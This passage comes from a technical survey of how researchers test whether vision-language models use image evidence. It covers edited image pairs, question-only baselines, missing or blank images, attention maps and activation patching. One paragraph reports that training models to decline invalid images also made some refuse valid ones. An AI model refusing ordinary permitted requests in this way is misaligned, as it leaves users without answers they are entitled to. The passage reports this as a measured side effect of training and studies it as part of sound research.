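| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.6 | 52.7 |

The best models seldom failed by repeating an answer, while GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, did so much more often. Kimi K2.6 is an exception to the general pattern, because it failed most pairs but hardly ever repeated an answer.

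The researchers also report accuracy on single images, which helps show how a model failed in the pairs it got half right. Kimi K2.6 scored 54.8% on single images, so it must have got exactly one answer right in about 26% of pairs. It gave the same answer to both images in only about 2% of pairs, so its error in the half-right pairs was usually a new wrong answer or no answer. Qwen3-VL-8B got exactly one answer right in about 38% of pairs and gave the same answer to both images in about 30%, so its error was usually the answer that was right for the other image.

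Models probably repeat some answers because they miss a small change in the image. On selected puzzles, Zhu and colleagues altered more and more of the relevant elements at once, and the collapse rate fell as the change became easier to notice. Simply memorising an answer to the question would not explain this improvement.

### Giving a model both images

The studies described so far ran a model on each image separately. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) also showed models both images at once. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered images, including ones that show objects with missing parts, unusual counts, changed logos and everyday objects in the wrong colour. It also includes brain scans in which the researchers replaced the tumour region with the same region from a different type of scan.

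When the models received both images, they had to compare the feature in question, and the labels didn't reveal which image was altered. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, across the benchmark's five kinds of image.

| Model | Ordinary image alone | Altered image alone | Both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 54.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 41.7 |
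| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 31.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 41.9 |

All eight models did much worse on the altered images, and most of their errors matched the usual fact. The size of the drop depends partly on the prompt, which stated the usual fact before the question. That fact supports the right answer for an ordinary image and the wrong one for an altered image, so stating it probably makes the drop larger. Sun and colleagues therefore call the benchmark a stress test.

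Seeing both images helped seven of the eight models, though Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than a point. The other, Gemma-3-12B, lost eight points. Comparing images made it harder for the models to judge whether an expected part was present, but it made the other four kinds of question easier. Even GPT-5, the best model with both images, was right only slightly more than half the time.

Magnifying the altered part of the image was less useful for most models. The researchers added either a crop of that part or an enlarged panel showing it. Crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and enlarged panels raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. For the six open models, even the more helpful view changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. Zhu and colleagues found a similar result with five models that can crop or otherwise process an image while they work. All five are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.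 They got both answers right in 7.1% to 10.6% of pairs, compared with 9.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself. Poor visibility is unlikely to be the main problem for these smaller models.

Zhu and colleagues also had models answer a question about the original image and then the same question about the altered image in one conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus got both answers right in 80.2% of pairs when it saw the images separately, but in only 49.3% when it saw them in one conversation, often because it repeated its first answer. GPT-5-mini fell from 45.3% to 27.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, from 77.1% to 76.6%, and GPT-4o improved from 23.3% to 31.0%.

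A likely reason for the harm is that a model in this test has already given an answer, whereas the models in PriVE-Bench saw both images before answering. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks. In either case, a model that sees both images has information it wouldn't have in ordinary use, so separate runs are the better way to learn how it handles a single image.

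### Artefacts and control edits

The main objection to these studies is that an edit can change more than the researcher intended. Erasing a leg may leave a smudge or the leg's shadow, and if that changes the model's answer, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model was responding to the missing leg. An edited image may also be so unlike anything in the model's training data that the model processes it poorly, and the researcher could then mistake a wrong answer for reliance on a prior.

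Tests on people deal with part of this objection. People's scores on CounterCount show that the altered counts are not simply hard to see. Agarwal and colleagues had three people check 4,960 edited images that had each made at least one model change its answer. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed that the original answer was still correct, so faulty edits can explain only a small share of the changes. However, people may not notice faint traces of editing that affect a model, and they are good at making sense of strange pictures.

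Inspecting the images by hand has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues discarded pairs with blur, editing noise or visible boundaries, but acknowledge that manual inspection was their only control for artefacts. Sun and colleagues also filtered their images and acknowledge that they can't fully rule out reactions to artefacts.

If the edits in CounterCount had merely damaged the images, the models' wrong answers should have been spread over several numbers, but about three quarters of those wrong answers were the usual count. A model may still fall back on its prior whenever a picture looks odd. It would then still be ignoring visible evidence, but the problem might be largely confined to odd pictures.

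Researchers can avoid editing traces by pairing images that were never edited. For the computer-drawn pairs in VisualFLIP, a program draws both versions from scratch. NaturalBench uses real photographs. Zhang and colleagues used microscope slides of tissue, which are hard to edit convincingly, and paired slides prepared at the same institution. The slides in each pair came from two patients who had the same type of cancer but whose medical reports differed on one finding, such as whether dead tissue was present.

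Two real slides will differ in many other ways, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the finding. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the direction of the change. They take the pairs for which a model gives the first slide's correct answer to only one of the two slides, and calculate how often that slide is the first. If the changes had nothing to do with the finding, this would happen half the time.

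Researchers who edit images can make a control edit, which changes an equally large area that is irrelevant to the question. Traces of editing should affect a model about equally wherever they appear in the image. Zhu and colleagues tried this with five models, and the table shows how often each model changed its answer, in percent.

| Model | After a relevant edit | After an irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
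| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96 | 2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 77 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 76 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81 | 40 |

Irrelevant edits had almost no effect on Qwen3.6-Plus's answers, so its changes after relevant edits can be attributed to the relevant evidence. GPT-5-mini's changes are harder to interpret because it also changed its answer after 40% of the irrelevant edits. Up to half of its changes after relevant edits could therefore come from general instability. Running it twice on the same unedited image would show how much of that instability is random variation and how much is a reaction to editing.

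*Evidence-RL* (2026) builds control edits into a training method. Blanking the whole image would show only that a model uses some part of it, so the method tests one region at a time. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question about an image.
2. The program picks a region that probably contains the evidence, using existing labels for the objects in the image.
3. It erases the region by replacing the vectors that represent it with the average of neighbouring vectors, and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls.
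4. It does the same with several other regions of equal area that lie apart from the evidence.

For a region R, the fall in step 3 is

s(R) = log P(y | I, q) − log P(y | I without R, q),

where y is the model's answer, I is the image and q is the question. If erasing R makes no difference, s(R) is zero. The program then compares the evidence region E with the control regions:

m = tanh[(s(E) − μ) / (σ + ε)].

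Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s over the control regions, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the model reacts only to erasing itself, s(E) will be close to μ and m will be close to zero. A positive m means the answer depends more on the evidence region than on the control regions.

To check the measure, the researchers used a box around a random object in place of the evidence region. The average value of m fell from 0.268 to 0.015, so m depends on where the evidence is. But m is noisy, and the evidence region had more effect than a random one in only 63.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. One reason is that the object labels weren't made with the questions in mind, so the chosen region may not contain the evidence.

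The method rewards a model for correct answers with a high m, a noisy measure of how much an answer depends on the evidence. This training raised Qwen3.5-9B's average across nine benchmarks from 62.5% to 73.8%. Training on the same data with a reward for correct answers alone gave an average of 61.2%, so including m in the reward apparently improved the training despite the noise.

Erasing a region tests less than altering it. If the probability of "red" falls when the cup is erased, the model was using something in that part of the image. But researchers have to show the model a picture of a blue cup to find out whether it would answer "blue."

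## Leaving out words, the question or the image

In the coarsest kind of paired comparison, researchers remove part of the input and check whether the model's answer stays the same. Deleting "cup" from "What colour is the cup?" removes everything the word contributed, but it also leaves a question that nobody would ask and that has no definite answer. A changed answer is therefore harder to interpret than it would be if "cup" had been replaced with "plate".

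### Shortened questions

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, gave three classifiers longer and longer beginnings of each question. They also compared the classifiers' answers to the same question across many images. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy, first half only | Questions with the answer settled by halfway | Questions with one answer for at least half the images |
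|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper LSTM with image | 54 | 37 | 40 | 56 |
| Hierarchical Co-attention | 57 | 42 | 49 | 42 |
| MCB | 60 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

With no question, the first model scored 24%. The whole question therefore added 30 points, and its first half added 13 of them.

Settling on an answer early can be reasonable. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the first model answered "umbrellas" after one word, "shadow" after two and "kite" after three. From "What type of surface" onwards it gave the right answer, "grass", so the remaining words may have been unnecessary. But it also settled on "yes" for "Is there a tram to the west of where the people are?" after only "Is there a". On yes/no questions, Hierarchical Co-attention was about as accurate after the first few words as after the whole question.

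The researchers also dropped one part of speech at a time. Removing question words such as "what" and "how" changed most of the answers, while removing pronouns changed the fewest. For yes/no questions, though, adjectives mattered most, probably because many of these questions ask about an attribute, as in "Is the cup empty?". Nouns mattered most for questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number.

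The last column of the table covers 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 images. Agrawal and colleagues called the models "stubborn" because they so often repeated an answer, but the correct answers repeat too. People asked "What covers the ground?" only about pictures with snow on the ground, so "snow" was right every time. On questions where a model gave the same answer for just over half the images, its accuracy averaged 56%, 60% or 73%, depending on the model, which is above its overall accuracy. Without knowing how often the correct answers repeat, it is hard to tell whether the models repeat their answers too often.

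### An empty question or an average image

In a further test, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the image with the average of many image vectors, and then did the same with the question. Restoring the question changed the models' answers much more than restoring the image did, so the researchers concluded that the answers depended mainly on the question.

Mudrakarta and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a test in which their network kept 44.3% of its accuracy with empty questions. Yet the first model in the 2016 study also kept about 44% of its accuracy without a question, scoring 24%.

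Mudrakarta and colleagues were studying the words, so they didn't blank out the image and had nothing to compare the 44.3% with. Agrawal and colleagues reported results for all four combinations in the 2015 paper that introduced the VQA dataset. They trained a separate model for each kind of input. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 29.66 (always "yes") | 50.39 |
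| With the image | 28.13 | 57.75 |

The image-only model did slightly worse than answering "yes" to every question, because a photograph doesn't reveal what someone will ask about it. The image helped only when combined with the question, adding 7.4 points. Most of that gain came from questions with answers other than "yes", "no" or a number, where the image added 13 points, compared with about 2 points on other questions.

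Common answers alone could therefore account for the scores both teams reported for models given no question. Those scores don't show that the models ignored the image, since even a model that recognized everything in it would fail without knowing the question.

### What a question-only model can show

Researchers can leave out the image when they test an existing model, or train a new model without images. The new model can learn every pattern in the questions that helps predict the answers. In the VQA v2 experiments, a model trained without images scored 48% on the original data, while a similar model with images scored 54%.

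The second model didn't necessarily get 48 of its 54 points from the questions. The two models learned separately, and the one with images may have used them to answer questions that the other had to guess. The question-only score measures how well a model can do on the dataset without images, so it doesn't show what a model with images does. The score also depends on training. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a question-only model scored 17.15% on an early dataset, while people who guessed without the images scored 7.86%.

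Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express what the data permit as a formula. Training lowers a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The lowest average loss that a model can reach from the question alone is H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question is known. With the image as well, it is H(A | Q, V). The difference is

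H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds. All of these quantities describe the data rather than any particular model. If the difference is small, training gives a model little reason to use the image, but the model may use it anyway.

An existing model may also miss patterns in the data. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes training a language model on some of a benchmark's questions, without images, and testing it on the rest. On two benchmarks, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 and 13.1 points. Testing the model without this training would have made both benchmarks look harder to guess than they are.

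Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model relies on such patterns when it has the full input. Like Kaushik and colleagues, they had models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A model trained on only the second sentence got 70% right, and one trained on both got 91%. They picked examples that seemed easy to guess and rewrote the first sentence to change the answer. In one, they changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which made the second sentence, about a girl riding her ox in a desert, true.

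A model that kept giving the original answer would have got every edited example wrong. The model trained on both sentences got about 73% of them right, but only 42% of those where the answer changed from "neither" to "follows". It was evidently using the first sentence much of the time, even though that sentence was often unnecessary in its training data.

A low score without part of the input can also be misleading. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset for the same task in which each sentence contains a code word. A in the first sentence and B in the second means "follows", A and F means "contradicts", and A and D means "neither". The other code words work the same way, so no single one reveals the answer. In an extreme version made up only of code words, a model given one sentence has to guess, but a model given both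 can get every answer right by memorising nine pairs.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in real data. A model that received only the second sentence scored 70.10%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. With "camera" as the extra word, the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction of the first sentence, apparently because the children near cameras in similar training examples were often smiling. A VQA model could likewise learn to answer "surfing" whenever a question asks about a sport and the image is mostly blue, and testing a question-only model would not reveal that shortcut.

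### Answering without an image

Many current VLMs accept a question with no image, so researchers can test the same model with and without the image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them without the images or any warning that these were missing. GPT-5 then checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did neither in more than 60% of cases on average. For most models, the figure rose to 90–100% when the prompt included instructions common in such tests, like telling the model to rely on the visual evidence.

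The models often described images that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro was asked for a diagnosis from missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types, and it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result. But the prompt in that test falsely stated that there was an attachment, which makes the mistake easier to understand.

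The researchers also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. They report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, but some of that is luck. One benchmark consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scores 80% with images could keep more than 60% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. For three multiple-choice benchmarks, the published counts give these accuracies, in percent, without and with images:

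| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

All three models did better than chance without images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores with images and the lowest without them, so its lead didn't come from better guessing. Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them, but by these counts Gemini 3 Pro's gain was slightly greater than its accuracy without images on the two medical and biological benchmarks. Results also differ greatly between benchmarks. The open models tested by Singla and colleagues kept less than a quarter of their accuracy when the images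 were removed.

How researchers announce the omission also matters. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro and rose in five. Asking a model to guess can therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much it can get from the text.

To see how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays without seeing them, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the text of 100,000 such questions. On new questions from the same dataset, it outscored the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result shows that the questions contain strong patterns, but not whether the VLMs relied on them.

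The researchers suggest removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This left about a quarter of each of the three benchmarks in the table, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Part of the fall comes from the selection itself, because it keeps only questions that the models got wrong without the image. The new score mostly measures how often seeing the image corrects a wrong guess, so it is a weak measure of performance on ordinary questions.

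Identical answers with and without an image don't prove that a model ignored the image. A model may call a banana yellow based on the photograph when it has one, and based on general knowledge when it doesn't. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model without an image can answer either directly from patterns in the text or from visual content it has made up.

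### Missing, blank and unrelated images

A missing image, a blank one and an unrelated one all lack the evidence needed to answer a question, but models can respond to them very differently. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, using questions about breast X-rays. They added the option "None of the above", which is correct when there is no valid X-ray. The table shows what percentage of the time four small open models chose it when asked for a standard diagnostic category.

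| Model | Real X-ray | No valid X-ray (average of the three conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8 | 91.7 |

Lingshu-7B chose "None of the above" only when it received an unrelated photograph. Its average of 20.6% implies that it did so for about 62% of the photographs. Testing it only with photographs would therefore suggest that it usually detects invalid images, while testing it only with blank images would suggest that it never does. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected most invalid images but also most of the real X-rays, so its refusals are weak evidence that it could tell them apart.

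In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found similar contrasts when they let models answer "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B answered "unknown" for 81% of images with heavy noise, 5% of images that were three-quarters black, and none of the questions without an image. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) takes the most common answer across a black image, a white image, random noise and an empty input. This avoids relying on a single baseline but hides any disagreement among the four answers.

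Larger models have the problem too. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with blank and unrelated images. Under an ordinary prompt, the models treated 76–100% of these images as valid. The published rates are 57–75% because they are shares of all inputs, including the quarter that had the right image.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never teaches a model how to respond to them. They trained ten models, some of them several times, to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The share of invalid images that led to an unsupported answer fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the training also led the models to refuse to answer about some valid images, and one model refused for 4–25% of them, depending on the training run. Most of the remaining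 unsupported answers involved a real image of the right kind that didn't show what the question asked about, such as a different chest X-ray.

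## Comparing and swapping internal activity between paired inputs

If a model answers "red" for both the cup and the plate, it may not have encoded the plate's colour, or it may have encoded it but not used it. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can compare that activity across the same pair of inputs.

A VLM turns the image and the question into a row of tokens, each a word, part of a word or a small patch of the image. It keeps a vector for every token and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads pass information between tokens, and an MLP processes each token on its own. The answer comes from the last token's vector in the final layer.

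In most current VLMs, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The image usually comes before the question, and in that case the image tokens have the same vectors whether the question mentions the cup or the plate. The two runs can then differ internally only at the question's tokens or later ones. If the pair differs in the image instead, every token from the image onwards can differ.

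### Comparing attention

An attention head gives each token it reads a weight, which sets how much of that token's information the head passes on. Researchers often plot the weights on the image tokens as a map of where the model "looked" while answering. But some regions get a high weight whatever the question is.

Relative attention removes this constant part by subtracting one map from another. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Without Images*, define it as

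A_rel = Norm(A(I, Q) − A(I, Q_ref)).

Here A(I, Q) is the attention from the answer to each part of image I when the model gets question Q, averaged over selected layers and heads. Q_ref is a generic request to describe the image, and Norm rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a bright window gets 10% of the attention under both prompts, while the cup gets 3% under the generic prompt and 9% under the question. Before rescaling, the difference is zero for the window and six percentage points for the cup.

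Subtracting the attention map for a generic description can also remove relevant attention. If the question is about the most conspicuous object, a generic description will draw attention to that object too, and the difference will be small. Subtracting the map for "What colour is the plate?" from the map for "What colour is the cup?" would avoid this and also cancel any attention that colour questions draw in general.

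The researchers used relative attention to check a training method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that receives enlarged views of the relevant regions. On a benchmark with boxes drawn around the evidence for each question, they set negative values to zero and measured the share of relative attention inside the boxes. Training raised this share from 26.0% to 29.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.6%. The two increases may be connected, but accuracy could also have improved for other reasons. The shares are hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the boxes cover, because evenly spread attention would produce a share equal to that coverage.

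*VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) presents an interactive tool for such comparisons. Users pick an image, type any question and inspect the 136 attention maps of a small version of LXMERT. They can then reword the question and display the difference between the old and new maps. When the question changed from "Is the train blue?" to "Is the train red?", one head linked "blue" to a blue train but didn't link "red" to it. The two questions can differ in only a few words, because otherwise the rows and columns of the maps don't line up.

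In another example, the model wrongly answered "yes" to "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?", although the picture had no knives. It correctly answered "no" when asked only about knives, and also when the question listed pizzas before knives. Jaunet and colleagues concluded that the model ignored the first item in such questions. They found 19 attention heads that reacted strongly to the word "both" and disabled them by making their attention uniform. The model then answered "no" in either order.

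On the 34 questions in their data that contained "and", disabling these heads raised accuracy from 62% to 76%, or about five questions. This is weak support for the explanation, because disabling the heads might simply make "no" more likely. Swapping the two items across all 34 questions barely changed accuracy, but that doesn't count against the explanation. A model that ignores the first item will get some questions wrong in one order and others wrong in the reverse order, so counting changed answers would have been a better test.

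Six experts in deep learning also used the tool to predict the answers of a model whose output they couldn't see. They predicted whether the model would answer correctly with about 75% accuracy, and its specific answer with 61% accuracy. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it is unclear how much the attention maps helped.

### Probes, the logit lens and the order of the prompt

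Attention weights show where information could have come from, but not what it was. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a fact, such as an object's colour, from a model's internal vectors. Zhou and colleagues used a probe to recover the true count from a model that gave the familiar one.

The logit lens requires no training. The last step of a language model turns a vector into a score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

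In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to study a pair of prompts that differ only in whether the image or the question comes first. Qwen3-VL-8B got all four answers right in 35.1% of NaturalBench's groups when the image came first, but in 27.0% when the question did. Three of the other four open models they tested also did worse with the question first, and Gemma-3-27B did about equally well either way. This is surprising, because a model given the question first could use it to find the relevant details in the image.

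The logit lens suggests that the model does extract details relevant to the question when the question comes before the image. With a question about whether an adult was chasing a child, this order changed the words decoded from some image patches, from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase", but the model still answered wrongly.

To find out why, the researchers examined 150 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got right with the question last and wrong with the question first. The answer's attention to the question peaked at 14.8% with the question last and 6.8% with it first. By the final layer, the correct answer had a probability of 0.85 with the question last and 0.14 with it first, but we can learn little from that gap because the researchers selected the questions for this difference in correctness.

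Another experiment avoided this problem by using 250 items chosen without regard to the answers. The researchers blocked the answer's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Attention blocked | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| From answer to question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| From answer to image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
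| From answer to random text of the same length | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The answer drew directly on the question when the question came last, and on the image when the question came first. Blocking the direct link from the image did no harm when the question came last, presumably because the question's tokens had already received information from the image and could pass it on. The experiment shows which tokens the answer draws on, but it can't fully explain the gap on the whole benchmark, because accuracy on these items was almost the same in both orders before blocking (57.6% and 58.8%).

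Repeating the question after the image brought the NaturalBench score back to 35.0%, but adding meaningless padding did not help. Comparisons of edited questions should therefore keep the prompt order fixed, since changing it can affect results as much as many of the edits do.

### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model that answers wrongly still contains the information needed to answer correctly. They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the colours, materials and shapes of objects in more than 6,000 photographs.

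Their probe builds on the logit lens. Suppose the question is about the colour of a yellow car. For each image token inside a box around the car, the logit lens ranks every word in the vocabulary, and the probe computes the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow". It combines these shares across the layers to decide whether the model has encoded the colour. It checks for the object itself in a similar way. The probe separated true combinations of object and attribute from false ones well, scoring 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

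By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. But a probe can find "yellow" for the wrong reason, for example because the surroundings make a yellow car likely. The researchers therefore derived a lower limit by running the probe on versions of the images with weaker evidence, such as ones with the object blurred or partly hidden. Among the model's errors, the true share with encoded evidence is at least

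1 − P(probe finds nothing in the original) / P(probe finds nothing in the weakened version).

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the original images. If it found nothing in about 69% of the weakened ones, the limit is 1 − 0.156/0.69, or roughly the reported 77.5%. The limit for Qwen is 61.0%. Both limits depend on the assumption that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly absent as when it is weakened.

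The probe also has an advantage over the model, because the researchers give it the car's location in the image. A model may encode "yellow" in the right place but fail because it attends to the wrong one. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors about twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it hadn't. This supports the researchers' distinction between missing and unused information, but doesn't confirm the percentages.

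### How activation patching works

A probe can find information that has no effect on the answer. Activation patching tests for an effect by copying internal activity from one run into another. With the red cup and its blue counterpart, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the picture of the red cup and save its internal vectors. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the picture of the blue cup with the same question. This is the altered run.
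3. Repeat the altered run, but at a chosen layer and token, replace the vector with the one saved from the clean run. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the result with that of the ordinary altered run.

A patch may move the answer towards "red" without changing the top choice, so researchers often measure the logit difference, D = logit("red") − logit("blue"). The effect of a patch is

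D_patched − D_altered.

Suppose D is 5 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and 0.5 after patching. The effect is then 4.5. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, divide the effect by the full difference between the two runs, which is 9 here. This gives a restoration score of 0.5, meaning the patch closed half of the gap. A score of 1 would mean it closed the whole gap.

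Some earlier researchers made the altered run by adding random noise to the image. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a meaningful alternative, such as replacing a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass. Noise can push a model's activity into a state that no ordinary picture produces, so a patch may seem important only because it repairs the damage. The goat photograph also has its own answer, which noise lacks, and this gives the logit difference a clear meaning. If a patch raises "puppy" over "goat", it must carry something that distinguishes the two images.

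The choice made a large difference for BLIP, an older VLM. With noise, only the last MLP layer seemed to matter, while the image pairs highlighted the middle layers. Replacing words in the question also pointed to the early and middle layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that pairs are more reliable than noise, and note that earlier research on language models had found the middle layers important too. This could not be checked directly because nobody knows which layers actually matter in BLIP.

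They also compared image pairs with edited questions for individual attention heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, seven heads had unusually large effects under both kinds of edit and across three datasets. Some of the same heads therefore seem to handle changed words and changed images, so studying one kind of edit may help explain the other.

Two photographs of different animals also differ in other ways. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) reduced this problem by changing only the object, attribute or relation that the question mentioned. They checked the edited images by hand and discarded about 10%. They kept a pair only if the model answered correctly for the original image and stopped giving that answer after the edit. Most questions were yes/no, so the model's new answer would usually have been correct too. Their patching results therefore describe how a model succeeds on a pair, and may not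 explain why it fails on other pairs.

Wang and colleagues also looked for heads that helped or harmed LLaVA's answers. Removing the ten most harmful heads for each type of question raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 88.5%, removing the ten most helpful lowered it to 82.3%, and removing ten at random left it nearly unchanged at 84.6%. They chose and tested the heads on the same questions, so these figures probably overstate the effects.

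### A blue banana and the answer "yellow"

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) applied most of these methods to ten VLMs of up to 72 billion parameters to find out why a model might call a blue banana yellow. The model could fail to encode the blue, which they call perceptual blindness, or encode it but still answer with the familiar colour, which they call an arbitration failure.

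They used 493 pairs of images in which an object has its usual colour in one and an unusual colour in the other. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token and compared the scores of the two colours, such as "yellow" and "blue" for a banana. In the final layer, the colour in the image scored higher for 58% to 96% of the altered images, depending on the model. Answering "yellow" for a blue banana is therefore less common than answering "blue", and rare for some models.

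To test whether the models encoded the colour less strongly when they failed, the researchers measured the distance between the vectors for the ordinary and altered images, at a layer before "blue" usually overtook "yellow". The average distance for successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for failures. Six of the ten models showed no statistically significant difference, and in three of the other four the distance was larger for failures.

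This distance reflects everything that differs between the two images, so it might not measure colour specifically. The researchers also trained probes, which performed well from the early layers onwards and were about equally confident for successes and failures. But they acknowledge that probes trained on specific colour labels would better test whether a model encodes the colour itself rather than something that goes with it. A probe could, for example, pick up traces of recolouring. The evidence makes it unlikely that the models failed to detect the edit, but it doesn't settle whether they encoded "blue" equally clearly in successes and failures.

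They found that the final gap between the scores of "blue" and "yellow" predicted a model's success rate much better than the strength of its encoding did. This is nearly true by definition, because they counted an answer as a success when "blue" scored higher than "yellow" in the final layer, and a model with a large average gap in favour of "blue" will usually meet that condition.

The researchers then used activation patching on 100 colour pairs for each of nine models. They copied vectors from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one, at one layer per model. Copying only the last token's vector, as is common with language models, changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0–1% of cases. Copying the vectors of all tokens changed it in 60–84%. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed from the colour in the image to the usual colour.

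| Model | All tokens copied | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

The image tokens account for nearly all the effect in seven models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, 25 of the 82 changes required both image and text tokens, although the text tokens alone changed nothing.

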